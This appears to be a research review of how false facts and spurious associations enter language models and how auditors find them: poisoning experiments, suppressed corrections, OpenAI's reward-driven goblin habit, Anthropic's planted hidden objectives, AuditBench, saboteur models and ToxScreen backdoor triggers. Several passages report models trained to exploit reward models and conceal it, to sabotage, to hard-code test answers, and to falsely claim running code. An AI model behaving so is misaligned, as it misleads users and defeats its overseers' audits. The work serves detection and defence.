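The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but they picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched controls did. For some models, this increase is small compared with the variation between training runs (Qwen3.5's 2.7% has a standard deviation of 3.4 points). But all eight models showed an increase, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if increases and decreases were equally likely.

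The program's error correction accounts for part of the gap. On a single question that separates the two capitals, the poisoned 0.5B model followed the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. At that rate, if its answers to the four separating questions were independent, it would follow the false capital on at least three in about 21% of games, close to the 21.3% in the table. The calculation ignores ties and mistakes on the other questions, so the match is partly luck. Error correction doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because the model chose the false capital in every direct probe but followed it on fewer than half of the game's separating questions.

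The direct probe may be too similar to the training text. Both consist of short statements about a country's capital, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on plain statements mostly learn which words go together. The 465 true statements are a less likely explanation, because false picks still rose only slightly when the researchers removed them in one extra run for each of the two smallest models.

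Another experiment shows that a model can have a false fact available but not use it. The researchers asked a poisoned Qwen2.5 1.5B for the currency used in the capital of France. It answered "Euro" when it gave only the currency, but London and the pound sterling when it had to name the capital first. In the first case, it may have retrieved France's currency directly, without needing a capital. Only four prompts, all for one trained model, met the researchers' strict conditions for this comparison. On a broader set of 231 questions, three poisoned models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly.

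Training the 0.5B model on 1,000 false statements per country instead of 500 raised its rate of false answers in the direct probe from 54.5% to 100%, but its rate of false picks in the game only from 17.7% to 21.3%.

A tester who counted only picks of the false card would have missed more than half of the drop in Gemma's accuracy. Gemma's share of right picks fell by 26.4 points, while its share of false picks rose by only 10.3. Many of the other errors were picks of unrelated cards, like Oslo in the example.

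### Facts that pass the direct probe

With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital, and so passed the direct probe, in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Each of those cases had 25 boards, or 375 in all. On 26 of these boards, the 0.5B model picked the false card where its matched control had picked the true one. Two clean models differed in this way on 3 boards on average. For the 1.5B model, the corresponding figures were 12 boards against its control and an average of 1.5 between clean models.

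A pass made little detectable difference to the decisions. The 0.5B model switched to the false card on 6.1% of boards for passing facts and 6.6% of boards for failing facts, after subtracting the disagreement between clean models. With so few countries, the true difference could be several percentage points in either direction.

On average, even the facts that passed had moved close to failing. Their average gap between the false and true capitals was -18.4 per token in the control and -0.15 in the poisoned 0.5B model. By the two-candidate formula, a fact with those gaps would go from a false share of about one in 100 million to 46%. For failing facts, the final gap of 0.30 corresponds to 57%, so the two groups ended up close together on either side of the 50% line.

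A tester with a matched control could therefore have found the damage by comparing scores on the direct probe instead of counting passes. But the tester couldn't have told from the scores which decisions were at risk. Across the training runs, the rank correlation between the score gaps and the changes in decisions ranged from -0.63 to 0.77.

A test that compares the scores of two candidate answers can pass a fact that the model gets wrong when it writes an answer. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false capital in 17 answers, and in ten of them the true capital had the higher score. None of the three models tested wrote the true capital when the false one had the higher score. The number of false answers also depended on wording. When the researchers asked Llama for a city and accepted only the bare name, they found one false answer in 12. Accepting complete sentences raised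 that to six, and asking for a sentence raised it to 11.

General benchmarks also missed a planted error. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 9B on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model switched to the false answer on all 12 direct probes of the spleen's location. They then tested it on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Only two of those questions are about the spleen's location, and the model got both right. Its overall score fell 8 points, but a control model trained on correct text about the spleen lost only 0.2 points less, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood.

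### Repair by training on the true facts

Further training could repair the model, using either text with the false statements removed or the true facts. Training on text with the false statements removed didn't work. In one experiment, the poisoned models began 146 of 165 answers with the false city after this training, up from 121 before it.

In this experiment, the false statements had replaced all the true ones about the chosen capitals. Training on the true facts then repaired the poisoned models' direct answers, and they preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. Yet they picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same extra training picked it on 88.4%.

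Tian and Rizoiu summarise this as a repair that restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. That description is a little misleading, because the poisoned models had picked the right card on 81% to 94% of boards before the repair. The repair itself made decisions much worse, but only in models that had first learned the false capitals. An equal amount of further training without the true facts did less harm.

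The repaired models chose the false capitals in only 25 of 825 picks, so they were no longer acting on them. But their answers had become almost uninformative. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't. They also got only 39.1% right on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where it makes no difference which one the model believes in. The clean models got 86.1% of these right after the same training. The experiment doesn't explain why training on true statements would damage the models' ability to answer these questions.

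The result comes from one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and three training runs, each with a different set of 11 capitals. The researchers had planned nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations. They excluded six because the models couldn't play the game well enough before any poisoning. In two others, some clean models also lost the ability to play after further training, so the researchers couldn't attribute the loss to the poisoning.

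The effect was weaker when the false statements stood beside true ones, as false claims on the web usually do. After the repair, both the poisoned and clean models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. The poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others. Some trace of the false statements remained, since the repaired models used the false capital on 125 of 165 boards when the prompt told them to, compared with 72 for the clean models.

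### Arson and the Australian bushfires

Misinformation is usually a story rather than a single wrong word like a false capital. For a realistic case, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires in the summer of 2019–20.

On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences since November. CNN (2020) reported the next day that these actions included cautions as well as criminal charges, and that police had charged only 24 people with deliberately starting bushfires. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match. According to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), one of the men accused of ignoring the ban had been cooking food in scrubland.

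Social media posts falsely reported 183 arrests for arson. Donald Trump Jr repeated a version of the claim on Twitter, where about 300 accounts had been promoting the hashtag #ArsonEmergency. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that many accounts using the hashtag behaved like bots or trolls, and that genuine users then spread the story further.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model (Qwen3.5 in the main text of their paper, Qwen2.5 1.5B in the appendix) on 100 passages from the misleading posts, mixed into ordinary text. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained control models on either corrected versions of the same posts or neutral text. They did three training runs for each kind of text and gave each resulting model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings, for a total of 36 answers per group. Two people labelled the answers without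 knowing which model had written them.

The models trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of their 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. The rate varied between runs (five, two and eight of 12 answers), but no control run had more than one such answer. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 assertions. Requests for a public briefing produced the assertion most often, in seven of nine answers.

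Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the number 183. Others referred to 13, 18 or 133 arrests, and one briefing stated that "13 people were arrested for arson". A tester who searched the answers for "183" would therefore have missed eight false accounts. The search could also have flagged accurate answers, because 183 is the correct number of people who faced legal action.

### Separating the number from the wording

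The Facebook posts changed both the number in the police report and its legal meaning. To find out which change led the models to learn the arson story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the two independently. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions.

| Wording in the training passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
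|---|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the arrest story from the wording and picked up only the number itself from the inflated figure. Twelve answers per version is a small sample, but the 12 questions from the earlier experiment gave the same pattern. With either number, the arrest wording led to at least 14 false assertions in 36 answers, while the charge wording led to none. A fact-checker who verified only the number would have approved the third version's answers, such as one that described the "24 people" as "arrested for arson".

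Correct text didn't teach the models the full truth either. When the training text had the correct wording and number, only one of the 12 answers was complete and accurate. In the Facebook experiment, the models trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as those trained on the false posts (17). The models trained on corrected posts had mostly learned that police had charged people, but they often gave the number as 14.

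The researchers also tested a simple decision based on the number of people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. They asked the Facebook-trained models for this number and checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. Early in training, the models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies and got 78 of the 96 threshold decisions wrong. By the end, they answered 183 only three times but got 86 decisions wrong, mainly because many replies now gave 133 instead.

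The decision errors are weaker evidence than the arrest story that the posts did harm, because models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and got 68 of the 96 decisions wrong. No model gave the correct answer of 24 at the end of training, so even the models trained on corrected posts got half of the decisions wrong.

When the prompt correctly explained the different kinds of legal action, the models trained on false posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of the 12 answers tested, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges. The explanation doesn't remove the false story from the weights, so it would protect only users whose prompts included it.

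### Falsehoods that a model corrects only when asked

A model can also act on a falsehood, or repeat it in a document, without having learned it in training. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the user's request contains a false claim. When asked to describe the Tesla Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car had reached customers in 2012. When the user also asked for formal prose in LaTeX for a literature review, limited to what they had outlined, the model described the car as making its public debut in 2008.

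The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each contained a false claim, and reviewed each one by hand. Between January and March 2026, they gave eight models each request on its own, then in up to ten versions with added context, such as the user's job, a word limit or an instruction to leave out extra explanations. The suppression rate is the share of claims that a model corrected in the plain request but accepted as fact in at least one of the other versions.

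| Model | Claims corrected in the plain request | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates are higher than the risk in a single conversation, because one failure in ten attempts is enough to count. When Chen and colleagues gave the models one version with all the added context, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the false claims, DeepSeek 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 4%. Ten independent attempts with a 4% chance of failure would produce at least one failure 34% of the time, close to Claude's suppression rate of 31%.

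Some of the added instructions also discouraged corrections. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the claims when the request had a 50-word limit and no instruction about what to leave out. When the user also told it to state the claim as fact and add no caveats, it accepted 90%. A model that obeys such an instruction may be following the user's wishes too closely, but this is hardly a routine request for a summary, so the milder instructions are better evidence. Adding only a phrase such as "no disclaimers needed" or "skip the intro" to the plain request raised acceptance by about ten points on average across six models, and adding only a length limit raised it by about nine.

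Lack of space doesn't fully explain the effect of length limits. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of the claims with a limit of 3,000 words, which leaves plenty of room for a correction, compared with 14.7% with no limit. GPT-5.1's acceptance rate hardly changed.

To see whether the models still recognised the errors, the researchers examined Qwen3.5 9B's activations on 134 claims that it had corrected in the plain request but accepted in a task. Its activations at the false claim were nearly identical in both cases, and so was the probability it gave the claim's wording (a correlation of 0.96). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it. Similar activations are weak evidence for this, because the model could process the claim the same way in both cases without marking it as false in either.

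Changing the activations provides better evidence. The researchers used 30 separate pairs of prompts to calculate the average difference between activations that led to a correction and those that led to acceptance. When they added this difference to the activations in one of the model's middle layers, Qwen3.5 9B corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims it had previously accepted. Some corrections included details that weren't in the prompt, such as the year in which Tolkien's son published *The Silmarillion*, so the model must have had the right information. An instruction to check the facts first, which any user could add, led the model to correct only 20.5% of the claims. However, changing the activations also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of general reasoning questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

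## Goblins and planted objectives: finding an association nobody had named

A tester who suspects that a model has learned the wrong capital for a country knows which question to ask. Finding an association that nobody suspects is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs and a tester can write prompts for only a tiny fraction of them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations detect only what their designers built them to measure.

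The medical knowledge graph and the confidence measures don't require a list of suspected associations, but they are designed to find wrong answers. A spurious association can change how a model writes without making any of its answers false. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed, in which the company checked the model for specific verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

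The creatures appeared mainly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often as before, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and the level didn't worry the company at the time. With so many users, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have come from a change in what people were asking about, for example if a new fantasy game had become popular.

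With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and the company looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses did. This ruled out a general fashion for goblins, which would have spread the mentions more evenly. The system prompt for Nerdy asked for "playful use of language", which explains part of the difference. But the mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI began to suspect the training.

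### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others, giving higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for the subject, but not for general style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A paired test could separate the effect of the word from that of the style by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance", leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring both versions. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or how large the differences in score were. The model would have learned to mention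 goblins in either case, because answers that contained them tended to score higher.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it doesn't directly explain the goblins in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This shows that the habit spread beyond the personality OpenAI had rewarded for it, although the rise would have added far fewer goblins without the prompt if they were much rarer there to begin with.

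Training on models' own answers can also spread a habit. Developers often reuse these answers as finetuning data. When OpenAI searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A model trained on them would learn the habit from the text, without being rewarded for it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality.

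This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality. The evidence that the Nerdy reward started it is more circumstantial, since OpenAI doesn't describe a matched control model trained without that reward.

### Why "frog" needed a separate judgement

The search of the finetuning data also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI classed as part of the same habit. It found mentions of frogs too, but most of those were legitimate.

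A tester can't tell from a word count alone whether a word is relevant where it appears. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. It suggests checking whether a word is more common than in a matched baseline, meaning text written for similar purposes and readers. This comparison helps with "goblin", which is rare in advice about ovens. But people do ask about frogs, so a tester has to read the surrounding sentences to see whether a mention of frogs is relevant.

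The habit is also a spurious association rather than an absorbed error, because the model brings up goblins where they have no connection to the subject. Calling an oven a goblin isn't a factual claim, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. For that model, the company added an instruction to Codex. According to Mother Jones, the instruction bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It suppresses the words without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch it off.

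The company found all this only because people had noticed the creatures. A similar habit with a less noticeable word might have taken longer to find.

### A planted objective

The goblin case can't show how many other associations OpenAI missed. To measure how well auditors find unknown associations, researchers have to plant one and not tell the auditors what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025).

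Researchers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these beliefs, including that reward models give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, even where it is completely out of place, and that they prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences. Each false belief leads to a spurious association, such as the one between recipes and chocolate. Further training then taught the model to hide what it had learned.

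Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective Marks and colleagues had planted. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Kocher and colleagues add that the work took tens of researcher-hours and that even this wasn't always enough.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, whereas nobody at OpenAI was looking for a habit involving goblins until a researcher happened to notice some. And once researchers know the answer, they can't repeat the same audit, which makes it hard to compare search methods.

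### Auditing agents

A language model can repeat the game as often as needed, because each run starts without memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic tested this idea with three agents, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

The first agent investigates a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its activations. Working alone, it found the objective planted by Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs, and it tended to stick to its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling therefore raised the success rate about as much as a few repeated attempts would, although the combining process also had to recognise the right answer.

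In one run, the agent came to suspect from the model's activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, and conversations with the model confirmed it. Anthropic found that access to the activations and to the training data was essential to succeed in this game. Outside testers of a commercial model normally have neither. The success rates may also be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it.

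The second agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and picks out the worrying ones. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read. The third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, so it can't test for an association that nobody has named. It told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

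A person and an agent can also audit models together. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues described such an audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The person and agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This was easier than finding the hidden objective, because nobody had trained these models to conceal their sabotage.

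### AuditBench

Results from a single planted objective may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Most are closer to the goblin habit than to a false fact. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models with sample conversations and in others with synthetic documents describing it. They then used one of two kinds of training on each model to stop it from confessing (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

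The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and most versions had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a model grader decided whether any described the hidden behaviour. The table shows the success rates for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw text completions, from prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
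| Many samples of what a user might write, produced with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many answers with forced opening words, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool has the model continue raw text, as in the test that revealed "vegetative electron microscopy", but without a snippet chosen to bring out a known phrase. It worked best on models trained on synthetic documents, with success rates of 82.6% to 86.6%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text.

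One model praised Anthropic's staff, which chatting with it rarely revealed but sampling the user's side of the conversation did. When researchers had the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. For the two models trained with the weaker method to not confess, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 and 14 of 16 runs. The clue came from the model's output, so the investigator didn't need to think of Anthropic first.

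The investigator also failed to make good use of other clues. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and an analysis of its activations pointed to competitive programming. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. In another case, summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator never used the text-completion tool in two thirds of runs when it had to write the prompts itself.

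Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from synthetic documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Real associations may be even harder to find, because they emerge from a much wider mixture of text and rewards.

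The scoring was also generous, because in a real audit someone would have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether there was anything to find. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the same clues.

### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can compare the two versions instead of searching the current one for problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, October 2025) showed that differences between the two versions' activations can reveal what changed, even when the models are processing text unrelated to the finetuning.

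The researchers ran a model on 10,000 random web texts before and after finetuning and calculated the average difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens. They used one technique to translate this difference into words. For a model trained on the false cake recipe, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model began a text about cake baking.

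GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Most had learned false facts, and the rest had learned behaviors such as giving risky financial advice or playing a word-guessing game. A model grader scored GPT-5's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Models with an average score of at least 2 | Models with an average score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the model | 82% | 24% |
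| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 is a lenient standard. For the false facts, an auditor only had to identify the general topic, such as cake baking. The auditor would still have to find out which claims about cakes were wrong, but that is a much smaller search, and a direct probe can complete it.

The clues were strong because every finetuning document dealt with the same subject. They weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text, even at one ordinary text for every ten documents. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 in any setting tested. Slocum and colleagues used that proportion when they implanted their false facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A wrong association picked up during broad training would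 therefore be much harder to find with this method than a planted one.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate comparison to identify individual activation features that caused the new behaviour. The method worked on ten models, which had also been narrowly finetuned.

Kocher and colleagues had more success with diluted training data by comparing the models' predictions instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a model gives every token a score, which it converts into a probability. Their method subtracts the score before finetuning from the score after it and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It repeats this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and ranks the tokens by how often they were recorded. A token that is recorded repeatedly has become more likely almost everywhere, even if the model never writes it. This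 method found more relevant tokens than activation differences, including when there was twice as much ordinary text as finetuning text.

The researchers also tried the method on an open copy of the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, and found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of one of the beliefs, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The results depended on the choice of text, and colour words came up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

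The figure of a third needs some caution because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs and counted broad words such as "math" and "Tech" as matches. With 52 beliefs on so many subjects, some common words would match one by accident. An auditor without the list of beliefs would see "chocolate" and still have to discover that the model adds it to recipes. Even so, a tester who doesn't yet suspect a particular association can use the list of tokens to decide which paired prompts to write. OpenAI had the earlier versions of its own models, so a comparison like this might have turned up "goblin" before anyone saw one in an answer.

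Outsiders can usually compare only the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues gave 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a language model describe the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar descriptions and checked the patterns on new prompts. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one, and wrote mathematical notation about twice as often. Google had not documented either change.

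The same approach failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out that assumption, and the model never stated it. Rare habits pose a similar problem, because 1,000 answers may not contain a single example.

All these comparisons also need an earlier version of the model that lacks the association. An error learned in pretraining, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", is already present when finetuning starts, so comparing the model before and after finetuning would not reveal it.

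### Full access to the weights, but no training data

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model may have all its weights but no earlier version and no training text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an auditor can find. Its benchmark contains about 800 poisoned models, each with 1 to 70 billion weights. In most of them, a hidden trigger in the prompt, such as a particular word, switches on an unwanted behaviour. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it or whether the model has been poisoned at all.

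An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the behaviour more likely, and use this to search for the trigger step by step. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found other strings of text that produced the same behaviour, which reveal a weakness in the model but not the planted association.

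Trying words one at a time worked better. The researchers put each of about 24,000 candidate words into roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. The planted trigger was first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

A real auditor would do worse, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The test already requires about 3.6 million answers per model. Searching all ordered pairs of the same 24,000 words would mean testing 576 million candidates.

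Ranking first isn't always strong evidence that a candidate is the trigger, either. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label too. In another, the typical random word overcame the model's refusal to answer harmful requests 53% of the time. An auditor would see that something was wrong with these models but couldn't pick out the trigger from the ranking.

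A calculation on the weights helped to narrow the list of candidate triggers. It measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the weights and the behaviour. Planted triggers usually lowered this measure more than other successful candidates did, so filtering by it removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

Poisoning also unexpectedly changed the models' TruthfulQA scores by up to 10%, upwards for some behaviours and downwards for others, while hardly changing their scores on three other general benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they measured them against clean models finetuned in the same way, which an auditor in this position wouldn't have.

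One group of models in the benchmark has no trigger word. These models write negatively about one particular person and otherwise behave normally. In the strongest example at each of six model sizes, between 55% and 100% of the answers about the person were negative. Of the cases in the benchmark, this one is most like an association learned by accident, because it links a subject to an attitude without a trigger. An auditor can't find it by searching for a trigger, and must first suspect that the model treats that person differently.

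In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a way to test a model for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They finetune the model on obvious examples of the behaviour but let training change only a small, random share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily under this restriction than one that has to learn it from scratch.

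Kane and colleagues ran one of their tests on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier study had found this behaviour only through a large automated search for prompts, and their own test prompts did not elicit it. When they trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by full training. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found, stayed at zero.

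Part of that gap may exist because developers specifically train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, which could make those behaviours harder to teach. The researchers have stronger evidence for Gemma 3, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations. Teaching it to express distress required changing a smaller share of its weights than in models from two other developers. It also learned this more easily than it learned to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence.

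The method still needs examples of a behaviour the auditor has already thought of. It could have confirmed GPT-5.1's tendency to mention goblins only if someone had already suspected it.

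## People and models as judges of what is wrong

Testing for wrong associations involves choosing what to test, deciding what is true, grading the answers and judging which errors matter. People did most of this in the cases so far, though models often graded the answers. Whether a person is needed depends on the task, and researchers have directly compared people and models on some tasks.

### Choosing what to test

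Auditing agents find some planted behaviours without a hint, but the goblins were found because a researcher had noticed the word. The evidence is better on the narrower choice of what a good answer should contain.

HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, comes with criteria written by physicians. A criterion might require the answer to tell the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations, with about 1,000 criteria, to Japan and tested how much of the writing a model could do.

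GPT-5.5 searched Japanese medical sources and drafted a new version of each criterion. A specialist physician then compared each draft with a plain machine translation. The specialists accepted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. Two other physicians, who didn't know where each text came from, had no objection to 93.6% of the results.

These rates don't measure what the drafts left out. A physician who starts from a finished list may not think of a missing item, and GPT-5.5 was working from criteria other physicians had written. GPT-5.5 also mostly added detail, while the physicians removed duplicates and split criteria that combined several demands. Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions after the specialists' check, and all five looked Japanese at first glance. In one, the institution had a Japanese name, but the service it referred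 to doesn't exist in Japan.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A model grader can judge what is true using what it learned in training, but it may then approve a falsehood that it also learned. The risk depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

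| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, random choice | Same wrong option, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Such mistakes could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies. They don't explain why pairs of models with the same architecture agreed more often than other pairs, by about 8 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions.

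Kim and colleagues then used the answers of each company's best model as the key to grade all the other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose the grader gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses all 20 that the grader missed. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions they both missed, the grader marks 72 of the weaker model's answers right instead of 60. A stronger model would lose credit for every question it gets right and the grader gets wrong.

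Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied graders that read free-text answers. Nine models graded 39 others on 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

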